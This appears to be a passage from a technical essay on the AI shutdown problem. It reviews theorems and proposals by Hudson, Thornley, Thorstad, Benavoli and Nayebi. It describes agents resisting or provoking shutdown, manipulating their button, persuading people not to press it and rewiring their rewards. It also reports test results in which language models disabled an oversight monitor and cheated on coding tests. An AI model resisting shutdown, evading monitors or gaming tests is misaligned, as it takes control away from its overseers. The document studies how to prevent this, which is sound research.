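Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, avoids giving shutdown a score. With every action, the agent also chooses whether to accept or refuse any change to its goal, including shutdown, that arrives through an approved channel. The agent can refuse without giving anything up, so it has no reason to make sacrifices to prevent a change in some other way. Hudson then replaces the agent's reward with the value each action would have under the original goal if the agent refused all changes, plus a small bonus if the agent actually chooses to accept them. The agent cares only about this immediate reward, which it receives before the action takes effect.

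In the running example, an agent that can refuse shutdown without losing utility gets 10 from the default action and 9 from resisting or provoking. With a bonus of 0.01, its best choice is to take the default action and accept shutdown, which scores 10.01. A bonus of 0.0001 or 1,000 would lead to the same choice, because every action that accepts shutdown gets the same bonus. Multiplying the original utilities by ten doesn't change the choice either. The agent also has no reason to provoke a press, because it gets the bonus for being willing to shut down, whether or not anyone presses the button.

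So in theory the basic method doesn't depend on a relative scale, though a trained system that estimates values imprecisely might still overlook a very small bonus. Like Holtman's agent, an agent using this method may interfere if doing so doesn't lower its expected utility, so Hudson says that disrupting an approved channel must lower it at least slightly.

An extension of the method does need a relative scale. Because the agent values its actions as if it will never accept a change, it has no reason to make the agents it builds accept changes. Hudson therefore adds a penalty for building agents that won't accept changes, and the penalty must be larger than the difference between the best and worst action values under the original goal. If those values run from 0 to 10, a penalty of 11 is enough, but it becomes too small if someone multiplies the goal by ten. A designer can avoid this problem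 by defining the penalty as, say, 1.1 times the difference. The method also assumes that designers can list the actions that would create agents that won't accept changes.

The conflict between indifference and sensible betting remains. Hudson's agent should bet sensibly on whether anyone will *ask* it to shut down, because the future it imagines can include requests that it refuses. But once it had made such a bet, it would have a reason to influence whether anyone asks. It would also accept terrible odds on a bet that it won't shut down, because it values each action as if it will never shut down.

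Hudson tested the method on small simulated agents that earned a reward of 32 for reaching a target and had to cross a tile that sent a shutdown signal 90% of the time. When only the approved channel was active, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 92% of 64 training runs. Agents given an ordinary reward of 2 or 128 for accepting did so in only 8% and 9% of runs, respectively.

This comparison is weaker than it looks as evidence against a well-chosen shutdown score. Neither 2 nor 128 is close to balancing a target worth at most 32. And in theory, agents offered 128 should have kept going back to the tile until a signal came, but most refused shutdown when offered it. Hudson had first trained all the agents on examples of refusing shutdown, and the later training apparently didn't overcome this.

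In a second experiment, where agents picked fruit, a large reward did produce the behaviour that Theorem 2 predicts. Agents often ignored ripe fruit next to them and went for supervised unripe fruit, because picking it could trigger a change to their goal and earn the reward. Agents with the transformed goal accepted changes about as often, but didn't try to cause them.

Hudson also described the transformed goal in words to three language models. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it saw them planning to cheat. When the prompt told them to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73% of cases. With the transformed goal in the prompt, they disabled it in 1% of cases, though they still cheated about 90% of the time. No bonus or penalty had to be balanced against the value of passing.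 However, the result shows only that these models could follow a description of the goal, and Hudson leaves training them on it to future work.

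## What an agent would pay to control its shutdown button

An agent with a badly chosen shutdown score will give something up to interfere with its button, and the most it will give up depends on how its designers put shutdown and normal operation on one scale. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves three theorems under weaker assumptions, which don't require the agent to maximise expected utility. Two of the theorems use only the order of the agent's preferences, so no choice of zero or unit can affect them. The third concerns how much an agent would give up to control its button.

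### Results that need only an order

In Thornley's basic setting, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the chance of a press, and a press shuts the agent down immediately. The first theorem has six premises.

- *Option set independence.* Whether the agent prefers one lottery to another doesn't depend on which other lotteries are available.
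- *Backward induction.* The agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step after each action, and judges its present actions by those predictions.
- *Indifference to attempted manipulation.* If two histories differ only in whether the agent tried to influence the button, it finds them equally good.
- *Indifference to shifts between equals.* Moving probability between lotteries that the agent finds equally good makes no difference to it.
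- *Transitivity*, as in the expected-utility axioms.
- *Better chances.* The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower chance of X.

An agent that meets these conditions will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers to keep running, and to cause one if it prefers shutdown. Suppose an agent prefers to keep running, and the chance of a press is 50% if it leaves the button alone and 10% if it interferes. Both actions lead to the same two outcomes, but interfering raises the chance of the one it prefers from 50% to 90%, so the agent interferes.

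It makes no difference whether the agent wants to keep running for the sake of a million paperclips or just one. In the previous section, the agent resisted when it stood to lose enough utility through shutdown compared with what it would lose by resisting. Here it loses nothing by resisting, so any preference is strong enough. The theorem doesn't assume continuity, so it applies even to agents that have no von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

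This result would not apply to an agent with no preference about shutdown, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that such agents will be rare. The theorem assumes option set independence, transitivity and completeness. If an agent that meets these conditions has no preference between two outcomes, it must rank them exactly equally, and the slightest improvement to either one would make the agent prefer it.

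In Thornley's example, an agent can have a short run or a long run, and can discover from zero to five facts in either. For runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. The six possible short runs and six possible long runs form 36 pairs. The agent can be indifferent between a given short run and at most one long run, so it prefers one run to the other in at least 30 pairs. In each of those, it has a reason to influence the button if it can do so without giving anything up.

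### How patience raises the price

Interfering with a button normally takes time, energy or computing power, so an agent with only a weak preference about shutdown might not do it. Thornley's third theorem deals with this case. Its "utilities" are scores for how far the agent achieves its goal at each step, such as how many facts it discovers, and not von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. The theorem describes a run of the agent by listing these scores step by step, and it marks a button press with the word "shutdown", which has no score.

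The theorem keeps the three premises of the second one and adds that two runs with the same scores and the same time of shutdown are equally good. It also needs some patience. Take a run in which the agent scores i at an early step and j at a later one. The agent is patient about this run if it would

- give up e at the early step to gain k × e at the later one, and
- refuse to gain e at the early step if that meant losing l × e at the later one.

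For every run and set of numbers that fit this description, the agent has at least one of two preferences. The first is to score i − e and carry on to score j + ke rather than score i and shut down before the later step. The second is to score i and shut down before the later step rather than score i + e and carry on to score j − le. An agent with the first preference would give up e to avoid shutdown, and an agent with the second would give up e to bring it about.

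The proof uses completeness, which means the agent finds carrying on with j either at least as good as shutdown or worse. If it is at least as good, carrying on with the improved trade is better than shutdown. If it is worse, carrying on with the spoiled trade is also worse than shutdown.

Thornley adds that k and l can be smaller for a more patient agent, so e can be larger when ke and le stay the same. This claim about magnitude passes the invariance test because k is a ratio of differences, the later gain divided by the earlier loss. But it comes close to restating what patience means. An agent that needs less later compensation for a given loss now will give up more now for any fixed later gain, whether or not a button is involved.

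The theorem also doesn't establish that an agent will pay in a given case, because it guarantees only that some future would be good or bad enough to make the payment worthwhile. In the abstract of the April 2024 preprint, Thornley wrote without qualification that more patient agents will pay greater costs to manipulate the button. The published abstract omits that sentence, but the paper still argues for the claim.

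How many facts the fact-finding agent would give up to avoid shutdown depends on how it compares running with being shut down. Suppose it would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and finds an extra step with no discoveries exactly as good as shutdown. Then it will give up 50 facts at the first step to survive and discover 101 at the second. If it disliked running so much that it needed 60 facts to make an extra step as good as shutdown, surviving to discover 101 would be worth only 41 second-step facts to it. At the same rate of exchange, it would give up about 20 facts at the first step.

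A discount factor makes the effect of patience easier to calculate. Suppose an agent makes one paperclip per step, worth 1, and scores 0 for each step after shutdown. It values each step at γ times the one before. By paying now, it can raise its chance of surviving the present step by 0.1, and if it survives, it will run forever. The later steps are worth

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ),

which is 9 if γ is 0.9 and 99 if γ is 0.99. The agent would therefore pay up to 0.9 paperclips in the first case and up to 9.9 in the second, from a stock it already has.

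These amounts depend on the difference in value between a step when the agent is running and a step after shutdown. In the table, a paperclip is always worth 1, and the other changes add or subtract value depending on whether the agent is running.

| Change | Running step | Step after shutdown | Most it would pay, γ = 0.9 | Most it would pay, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 9.9 |
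| Add 1 to every step | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 9.9 |
| Add 1 to running steps only | 2 | 0 | 1.8 | 19.8 |
| Subtract 1 from running steps only | 0 | 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Subtract 2 from running steps only | −1 | 0 | 0.9, to raise the chance of shutdown | 9.9, to raise the chance of shutdown |

Adding 1 to the reward at every step, including those after shutdown, only moves the zero point of the utility scale and leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, but adding 1 only while the agent is running makes it favour longer runs. A designer who penalises the agent for using electricity, or rewards it for staying online, therefore changes how much it would give up to protect itself from shutdown.

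Patience makes such a difference here because survival brings an endless series of later steps. If survival brought only a single prize of 100 at the next step, the two agents would give up almost the same amount for it, 90 for the less patient agent and 99 for the more patient one. If the prize were fifty steps away, they would give up about 0.5 and 61.

An obvious remedy is to train the agent to dislike manipulating its button, but this aversion has to outweigh what the agent would give up to control the button. In this example, an aversion worth 5 would stop the agent with a discount factor of 0.9, but not the one with 0.99. Thornley worries that an aversion strong enough for every situation in training could be too weak when the agent meets a much larger opportunity. It might also be too narrow. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still build a decoy button or talk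 people out of pressing the real one. Thornley considers making agents impatient instead, but an impatient agent is less useful because it neglects investments whose benefits come later.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes giving up completeness. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A POST agent has preferences among complete runs that end in shutdown after the same number of steps, but none between runs of different lengths.

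Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No single utility function fits these choices, because pistachio would need the same utility as both mint flavours, while mint with chips would need a higher utility than plain mint.

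A set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences, as a single function can for complete ones. On the usual reading, the agent prefers one outcome to another when every function in the set gives the first a higher number, and it lacks a preference when the functions rank the outcomes differently.

For example, suppose a POST agent wants paperclips and can have short or long runs. We can represent its preferences with a set of functions, one for each value of t, that score a short run by its number of paperclips and a long run by its number of paperclips plus t. In every function, the gap between long runs with one paperclip and three is twice the gap between long runs with one and two. But the gap between a short run with one paperclip and a long run with three is 2 + t, which can be positive, negative or zero depending on the function. The agent's preferences don't determine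 the size of this gap, so no measurement could reveal it.

Incompleteness can be milder than this. If t could only lie between −1 and 1, the long run with three paperclips would definitely be better than the short run with one, but by anywhere from 1 to 3. In a POST agent t has no limits, so no number of extra paperclips could make the agent prefer one length to another.

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between different lengths need not also choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley's reason is that a competent agent never completely rules out any length, whatever it does. Resisting and allowing shutdown are therefore both lotteries over the same possible lengths, and the agent can prefer one to the other.

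The preference comes from a further principle. Thornley expects competent agents not to pay to shift probability between outcomes if they lack a preference between them. For example, if a wheel will decide which free ice cream you get, and you have no preference among the flavours on it, you wouldn't bribe the shopkeeper to make one flavour more likely. Applied to run lengths, this principle gives a condition called Neutrality. If one lottery is at least as good as another given each possible length, and better given some length, the agent chooses it, even if the other makes a long run more likely.

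In Thornley's example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or give up one paperclip to resist it.

| Action | Paperclips in a short run | Paperclips in a long run | Chance of a long run | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, while a neutral agent allows it, because allowing it yields one more paperclip however long the agent ends up running. An agent that would otherwise give up 9.9 paperclips for a better chance of survival won't give up even one under Neutrality, however patient it is.

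The set of utility functions alone would not settle this choice. With t at 0, resisting scores higher, by 1.8 to 1.2, but with t at −2, allowing scores higher, by 1 to 0. An agent that preferred an option only when every function ranked it higher would therefore have no preference. The principle about not paying for shifts supplies one, but it requires giving up the independence axiom, which Thornley shows that neutral agents violate.

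An agent with incomplete preferences could also make a series of trades that leaves it worse off, for instance by swapping mint with chips for pistachio and then pistachio for plain mint. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers call that irrational because it lets past choices affect present ones, but this is not a serious worry for a designer who only needs the agent to stick to its plan.

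To train POST agents, Thornley and several co-authors reduce the reward when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length, and prevent it from seeing or remembering which lengths it chose before. The agent then does best by varying its choice at random. Thornley reports that the method worked well in simple agents. Those results support the claim that POST is trainable, but they provide little evidence about systems that could find ways to resist shutdown.

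### Where sizes matter again

Neutrality settles a choice only when one action does at least as well as the alternatives for every length of run. Thornley describes an agent that manages money and can earn its user either $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. Earning $1 now is better if the run is short, but waiting is better if it is long, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice.

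Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. The agent works out each action's expected utility given each possible length, adds these up regardless of how likely each length is, and chooses the action with the highest total. If a dollar counts equally at both lengths, earning $1 now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits.

Like the sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities, this sum requires an exchange rate but no common zero. Here the exchange rate is between run lengths. If a dollar in a short run counted for more than twice as much as a dollar in a long run, the agent would take the $1 now.

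The agent's choices can reveal the exchange rate. Thornley adapts a method of Frank Ramsey's in which the agent compares two coin tosses, each equally likely to lead to a short run or a long one. One gives an extra dollar if the run is short, and the other if it is long. If the agent is indifferent, a dollar counts equally at both lengths. Designers can train the agent to be indifferent at whatever rate they like. If they make an extra $1 in a short run count as much as an extra 50 cents in a long one, the agent will behave as if short runs were half as likely as long ones.

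(Thornley sees an advantage here over Armstrong's and Holtman's corrections, because a neutral agent can take the possibility of shutdown seriously when it decides what to invest in.)

Once sizes count, a neutral agent may sometimes find it worthwhile to resist shutdown. In a variation on the paperclip example, the agent sees surviving after resistance as a sign of its own power, so it expects 10 paperclips in a long run if it resists but only 3 if it doesn't. If paperclips count equally in short and long runs, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 10. To make the agent allow shutdown, designers would have to count a paperclip in a long run at less than a seventh of one in a short run.

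Thornley thinks such cases will cause little trouble. Surviving without resistance may be good news too, because it suggests that people will let the agent continue. And if surviving after strong resistance is a sign of power, surviving after a feeble attempt is a better sign, so the agent will put very little effort into resisting. This second argument is less reassuring if the agent is powerful enough for a feeble attempt to succeed.

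The agent may also pay to commit itself before it learns something. In another of Thornley's examples, a coin toss will show whether staying on would be profitable, and the agent can first build a robot that will resist shutdown if it would. If shutdown comes early, the agent expects $2 with or without the robot. If shutdown comes later, it expects $2.50 without the robot and about $3.33 with it, because the robot makes long runs more likely to be the profitable ones. The agent doesn't build the robot if it costs $1. But if the agent gives early and later shutdown equal weight, it would pay up to about 42 cents, so a neutral agent would still pay something to influence its button. Thornley advises making such commitments expensive. He adds that a neutral agent would choose the cheapest way to commit itself, and that people could probably see it doing so.

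### Does an agent want to survive in the first place?

Thornley's first theorem describes what an agent will do if it prefers to keep running, but it doesn't show that future agents will have that preference. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the usual arguments for expecting it leave out important premises. He asks whether agents would resist shutdown when their actions threaten an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, which is a narrower question than Thornley's.

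The best-known argument starts from the fact that staying on helps an agent achieve almost any goal. Thorstad objects that an agent may have several goals, and that staying on might serve one but frustrate another, such as respecting what people want. To predict what the agent will do, we need to know its goals and how much weight each has.

This is again a question about ratios. Suppose the paperclip agent with a discount factor of 0.99 also cares about people's wishes, and considers overriding a shutdown request as bad as losing d paperclips. It will resist shutdown to raise its chance of survival by 0.1 only if d is less than 9.9. Knowing that it wants paperclips, and that shutdown would stop it making them, doesn't tell us whether d is less than 9.9.

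Thorstad also examines a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that is meant to work without this knowledge. It assumes that every reward function that fits an agent's training is equally likely. If a function makes shutdown the best choice in a new situation, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to produces a function under which shutdown is no longer the best choice, provided the agent is patient enough. The more such states there are, the smaller the share of functions that favour shutdown. Thorstad finds the assumption of equal likelihood implausible because modern systems generalise from their training. For example, a system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

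This seems right about the theorem, but generalisation doesn't guarantee a large d. An agent can learn that people dislike it when systems override their requests and still give that little weight. Thorstad's objection removes a reason to expect resistance, but we would need evidence about the agent's actual weights to know whether it would resist.

### Preferences that change when someone asks

Thorstad's second objection is that agents' preferences can depend on what people ask of them. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but prefers to drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running until someone asks it to shut down, and then prefer to shut down.

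A request could have this effect by changing the agent's beliefs. If people urgently want to stop the agent, something may be badly wrong, so it should think a catastrophe more likely. The robot in the off-switch game reasons in a similar way. Whether the agent then prefers shutdown depends on the stakes. If the request raises the chance of catastrophe to 1%, an expected-utility maximiser will prefer shutdown only if the catastrophe is more than 99 times as far below shutdown as normal operation is above it. If the chance rises to 10%, the catastrophe need only be more than 9 times as far below.

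The agent may also find it worse to touch the button after someone has asked it to shut down, even if it doesn't otherwise mind whether it does. Once the history includes the request, such an agent violates Thornley's premise of indifference to attempted manipulation, so the first theorem no longer applies.

Thornley's papers predate this objection, but his doubts about training an aversion to manipulation apply to it. An agent's respect for requests would also have to be general and strong enough, and nobody can yet check this inside a trained system. Thorstad answers that an agent can often fail to do what people want without being so indifferent to them that it would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning, just as his dog doesn't always obey him but won't eat him.

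Thorstad and Thornley partly want different things. Thorstad wants to know whether the theorems make catastrophic resistance likely, and without further premises the theorems don't. Thornley wants assurance that an agent will allow shutdown even if other safety training has failed, and a plausible story about well-behaved agents can't provide that.

The appeal to requests also has a gap, because in Thorstad's model people have already made or withheld the request when the agent decides what to do about the button. An agent that obeys requests but would rather not receive them may try to stop people from making them, just as a dog that always drops food on command can still learn to eat where its owner won't see. An agent that wants the information in a request has less reason to avoid it, but the first theorem could apply again, with "request" in place of "press", to an agent that simply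 dislikes disobedience.

### The cost of not caring how long a run lasts

Thorstad's third objection is that remedies like POST make agents perform worse. He discusses a 2026 study in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents to collect coins in a small grid. The agents could lengthen their runs by moving onto a button. The researchers scored neutrality by how evenly an agent spread its runs over the possible lengths, and usefulness by the coins it collected as a share of the most it could have collected in a run of that length. Thorstad reports that the trained agents came close to the best possible result on both measures.

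Dividing by the best possible result gives every length the same range, as the equal-range rule does when adding people's utilities. An agent gets the maximum score for collecting the only coin available in a short run, and it can't score higher by collecting a hundred coins in a long one. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues distinguish this measure from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers two. An ordinary agent always lengthens its run and collects two. A neutral agent picks each length half the time and averages 1.5. If the long run offers a hundred coins, the ordinary agent collects 100 and the neutral agent averages 50.5. Thorstad points out that the neutral agent's loss can grow without limit. Coins have a natural zero, so we can also express the loss as a proportion of what the ordinary agent collects. With two equally likely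 lengths, that proportion is always below half.

The loss could be larger after deployment. Thornley expects a deployed agent to regard every length as possible and to stop choosing lengths at random. It would then go straight for the coins without using a step to lengthen its run, so it might collect one coin when it could have had a hundred. The people in charge could prevent this by leaving it running, and the proposal is meant to keep that decision with them.

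It is more troubling when the agent provokes its own shutdown. Thornley describes an agent that can earn its user $1 by honest work or $2 by theft. Either way, it will earn a further $100 if it is still running at the next step, which has a 99% chance after honest work and a 1% chance after theft. On average, the user ends up with $100 from work and $3 from theft. A neutral agent steals, because theft brings in one dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down.

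Thorstad compares this kind of reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. Whether or not you go to jail, you will be richer if you don't pay, so you shouldn't pay. The argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley had already discussed a similar case, in which a shady character offers to protect your car for $10. Refusing is a mistake because you would rather pay and keep your windscreen than keep the $10 and lose the windscreen. A POST agent has no such preference for a long run over a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. This answers the charge that the agent is confused, but the user still loses $97 on average.

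Neutral agents still avoid some dangers. Thornley counts only a specific shutdown signal as the end of a run, so a robot that a car has wrecked is still "running" and achieving nothing. In his example, a robot waits for a gap in the traffic before crossing a busy road, because waiting scores 3 and crossing at once has an expected score of 2.

As for theft, Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike breaking the law. If theft then scores 0 instead of 2 at the first step, honest work is better at every length and the agent chooses it. This remedy works only if people notice what went wrong. They would probably notice a theft. But an agent could also annoy its users for a tiny gain and lose years of useful work when they switched it off, and they might not realise how much work that choice had lost.

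## Giving shutdown infinite priority

A designer who can't decide how much an agent should value obeying a shutdown command relative to its task might make obedience worth infinitely more. The agent would then never disobey for the sake of its task, and the designer wouldn't have to choose an exchange rate between the two.

No von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function can express this priority. Suppose people have told an agent to shut down, and there are three possible outcomes. In S, the agent shuts down with its task unfinished. In T, it disobeys and finishes the task. In O, it disobeys and fails at the task anyway. The agent prefers S to T and T to O. If these outcomes had ordinary utilities, the continuity axiom would require the agent to prefer T to a gamble between S and O when the chance of S is small enough. But an agent that puts obedience first prefers the gamble to T even if the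 chance of S is one in a trillion.

No positive real number is infinitely larger than another, because enough copies of the smaller one always add up to more than the larger. Mathematicians call this the Archimedean property, so decision theorists call preferences "non-Archimedean" if they put one consideration infinitely far above another.

### Utilities in layers

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that if an agent obeys all the expected-utility axioms except perhaps continuity, we can still describe it with expected utilities, but each outcome may need a list of numbers instead of one. The agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of the first number, uses the second only to break ties in the first, and so on down the list. Such a list is called a lexical utility, after the way dictionaries order words.

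The shutdown example needs two layers. The first number is 1 if the agent obeys and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is 1 if it finishes the task and 0 if it doesn't. So S is (1, 0), T is (0, 1) and O is (0, 0). In a fourth outcome, F, the agent finishes the task just in time and then obeys, which gives (1, 1).

A lottery that gives a 1/k chance of S and otherwise O has an expected value of (1/k, 0), which beats T's value of (0, 1) however large k is. If the chance of S is zero, the lottery is just O, and T is better. No chance of S makes the agent indifferent between the lottery and T, so S is not any finite number of times as good as T.

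Lexical utilities also leave more freedom to rescale. We can change the zero and unit of each layer separately, and we can add any multiple of the first number to the second. Adding five times the first number turns F into (1, 6) and S into (1, 5), and leaves T and O unchanged. The agent's choices stay the same, because it compares second numbers only when the first numbers tie, and in a tie both second numbers increase by the same amount. But T's second number was higher than S's before the change and is lower after it. The agent's preferences therefore don't determine which of the two is better "as far as the task goes".

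The agent's preferences do determine how task gains compare with each other. The agent finds a coin toss between F and O exactly as good as one between S and T, so the step from S to F equals the step from O to T on both sets of numbers.

Representing utility as a list of numbers avoids two problems with adding an infinite bonus for obeying to a single utility. Benavoli and colleagues point out that an agent with such a bonus would be useless, because infinity plus a good result is no larger than infinity plus a bad one. The agent would also value a 1% chance of obeying the same as a 99% chance, since both would have infinite expected utility.

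### Does a useful agent need layers?

Benavoli and colleagues argue that an agent needs lexical preferences to be both useful and easy to shut down. They extend their signalling game so that every act specifies whether the robot is on or off and how it does the task. The robot should never block a shutdown that the human has asked for or cause one that she hasn't.

They also assume that her preferences about the task and about shutdown are independent, meaning that she ranks ways of doing the task in the same order whether the robot is on or off, and that her preference between on and off doesn't depend on the task. They justify this by comparing the command to an emergency stop. Given this independence, total utility is the sum of a score for being on or off and a score for the task.

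Suppose task scores run from 0 to 1. If the robot is never to block a shutdown, being off must score more than 1 point above being on, or a good enough task would outweigh shutting down. If the robot is never to cause a shutdown, being on must score more than 1 point above being off. No fixed pair of scores meets both conditions, so the scores must depend on what the human has asked for. One way to do this is to give a bonus to whichever state she requested.

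This makes the bonus hard to learn from examples of her choices. If the examples don't record what she had asked for, the robot learns only whether she more often preferred it on or off, and it will tend to block shutdowns or to cause them. Benavoli and colleagues suggest building the bonus in and having the robot learn only the task scores.

If each task score is at most 1, a bonus above 1 for obeying the shutdown instruction is enough to outweigh one task. With k tasks the total score can reach k, so the bonus must be larger than k. If there is no limit on the number of tasks, no finite bonus is always large enough. The paper concludes that the shutdown instruction should have lexical priority, meaning that no total task score can outweigh it.

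For a single task, Benavoli and colleagues prove that the finite bonus and the lexical utility rank all acts identically. They describe the finite version as unique except for its zero and unit, but a ranking of finitely many sure acts can't fix the size of the bonus, since bonuses of 2 and 200 give the same order. Lexical layers are needed only if the total of task scores is unlimited. A designer could instead cap the total or let the bonus grow with the number of tasks.

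### Five objectives with large weights

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) takes the first of these routes. The agent plays a version of the off-switch game in which it can also send messages to the human. The agent multiplies its scores on five objectives by weights and adds them up, and the task score must lie between −B and B. The table gives example weights that meet Nayebi's conditions when B is 1.

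| Objective | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 304 |
| Access to the switch | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as before, down to −1 if not | 203 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 202 |
| Low impact | 0 if a range of other goals stay as achievable as before, down to −1 if not | 201 |
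| Task | −1 to 1 | 1 |

Writing w₁ to w₅ for the weights, the conditions are

w₁ > w₃ + w₄/2 + B·w₅

w₃ > w₄/2 + B·w₅

w₄ > 2B·w₅/c,

where c is the smallest low-impact penalty that an action can incur, apart from zero. In the example c is 0.01, so w₄ must be above 200.

The agent always waits, whatever it believes about the task, because the worst score it can get by waiting is higher than the best it can get by acting without approval. If it waits but also lies, has the greatest possible impact and does as badly as possible at its task, it scores 304 − 202 − 201 − 1 = −100. If it acts without approval but does everything else perfectly, it scores −304 + 202 + 1 = −101.

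Nayebi calls this combination lexicographic because the first four objectives dominate the task. But the weights are finite, so the sum is an ordinary utility function that satisfies continuity, and every pair of objectives has an exchange rate. With the weights in the table, destroying the switch lowers the sum by 203 and telling a lie lowers it by 404, so the agent would destroy the switch rather than lie. This choice never arises in Nayebi's model, where waiting leaves the switch intact, but it might arise elsewhere.

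The guarantee also weakens if the agent has to learn its objectives. Nayebi proves that the chance of a violation is at most a constant times the agent's total error in estimating and maximising the sum. For the example weights, the constant is about 101, so keeping the bound below 1% requires an error under 0.0001, on a scale where one lie lowers the sum by 404. Wider gaps between the weights allow much more error. If the first four weights are ten times larger, one lie lowers the sum by 4,040 and the error can be about 0.11 for the same bound.

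### The no-go result for a single reward

Nayebi presents the design as a way round an impossibility result about agents that maximise the discounted sum of a single reward. The result concerns environments in which shutting down gives a reward of 0 from then on, a "rewire" action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the largest genuine reward, and some states that people regard as catastrophic carry a positive reward.

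In such an environment, the agent refuses to shut down whenever it expects more than 0 from carrying on. It also rewires itself as soon as it can. If genuine rewards are at most 1 per step, the constant is 3, and the discount factor is 0.9, then genuine rewards are worth at most 10 in total and rewiring is worth 30. Nayebi also adds a prize of half the constant that the agent can reach only through a catastrophe. The prize still exceeds every genuine reward, so an agent that can't do better elsewhere pursues it through the catastrophe.

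Nayebi concludes that no single reward satisfies all the requirements of Soares and colleagues across environments of this kind. This is less general than it sounds, because the premises already describe a badly chosen reward, one that gives nothing for shutting down on command, for example. Nayebi's own agent also maximises a single number, the weighted sum, and it behaves better because the sum includes a large score for deference. The argument about rewiring would apply to the weighted sum too if the agent could overwrite it with a larger constant. In the 2026 version of the paper, Nayebi recommends writing fixed objectives into the agent's code and counts any change to them as a form of impact.

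### When a million is as good as infinity

Nayebi's third condition compares the largest possible gain from the task with the smallest possible penalty. The same comparison shows when a finite weight matches absolute priority.

Suppose an agent maximises

W × (chance of obeying) + (value of the task),

where the task is worth between 0 and 1. Suppose also that any two actions that differ in the chance of obeying differ by at least one in a million. Choosing the action with the lower chance then costs at least W/1,000,000, and the task can repay at most 1. If W is above a million, the agent never makes that trade. When two actions leave the chance of obeying the same, it picks the one that is better for the task. These are exactly the choices of an agent with a lexical utility.

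| Weight on obeying | Task gain that makes up for a one-in-a-million loss |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 500,000 | 0.5 |
| 2,000,000 | 2, more than the task can offer |
| Absolute priority | No amount |

So "obeying matters half a million times more than the task" is a meaningful claim about a ratio of differences. It means that the step from disobeying to obeying is 500,000 times the step from the worst task result to the best. It also implies that the agent will accept a one-in-a-million drop in the probability of obeying for a task gain of 0.6 but not for 0.4. If an agent always refuses that drop, we can infer only that its weight is at least a million. Distinguishing a weight of two million from an infinite one requires an action with a smaller effect on that probability. For a gain from the worst task result to the best, an agent with a weight of two million would accept a drop of one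 in ten million, which lowers its expected utility by 0.2, while an agent that gives obeying absolute priority would refuse.

The match therefore holds only in a limited environment. With a thousand tasks, each worth up to 1, the weight would have to be above a billion.

Neither kind of priority determines how to trade obedience now against obedience later. Nayebi's guarantee for many rounds holds only if one unapproved act loses more than later rounds could make up. Those rounds have deference scores too, so a larger weight on deference increases both the loss and the amount they could make up. Nayebi notes that a larger weight is not enough if the discount factor is 1/2 or more, and suggests clipping the rewards. An infinite weight would not be enough either. With a discount factor of 0.9, acting once without approval loses 2 points of deference, and the later rounds could together gain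 as much as 2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 18. An agent that maximises its total obedience might therefore disobey now to be more obedient later.

### Negligible chances

If a robot gives obeying shutdown absolute priority, its task affects its choice only when two actions give exactly the same chance of obeying, which is rare. Suppose the robot is fetching tea, and one route passes a machine that has a one-in-a-trillion chance of interfering with the shutdown signal. The robot takes the other route, however long it is. It may never bring the tea, because it also keeps checking its receiver as long as each check makes the slightest difference to the chance of obeying. For this reason, Soares and colleagues didn't want an agent to preserve its ability to shut down at all costs. Benavoli and colleagues raise the same problem for a rule against killing. Driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident,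 so a robot that gives the rule absolute priority may refuse to drive to get a coffee.

This objection also applies to any finite weight large enough to produce the same choices as absolute priority. An agent with a weight of two million would give up its entire task to avoid a one-in-a-million loss. With a weight of 10,000, the robot would ignore the one-in-a-trillion risk for almost any task. But it would also accept a 1 in 20,000 chance of disobeying for a task gain above 0.5, and somebody has to judge whether that is acceptable.

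One reply is to ignore effects below some threshold. Nayebi suggests a version of the low-impact score that counts only the part of an impact above a chosen margin. With a margin of 0.01, an impact of 0.009 costs nothing. (Nayebi's alternative is to round impacts up to the next step, which makes the weights easier to set but turns an impact of 0.0001 into one of 0.01.)

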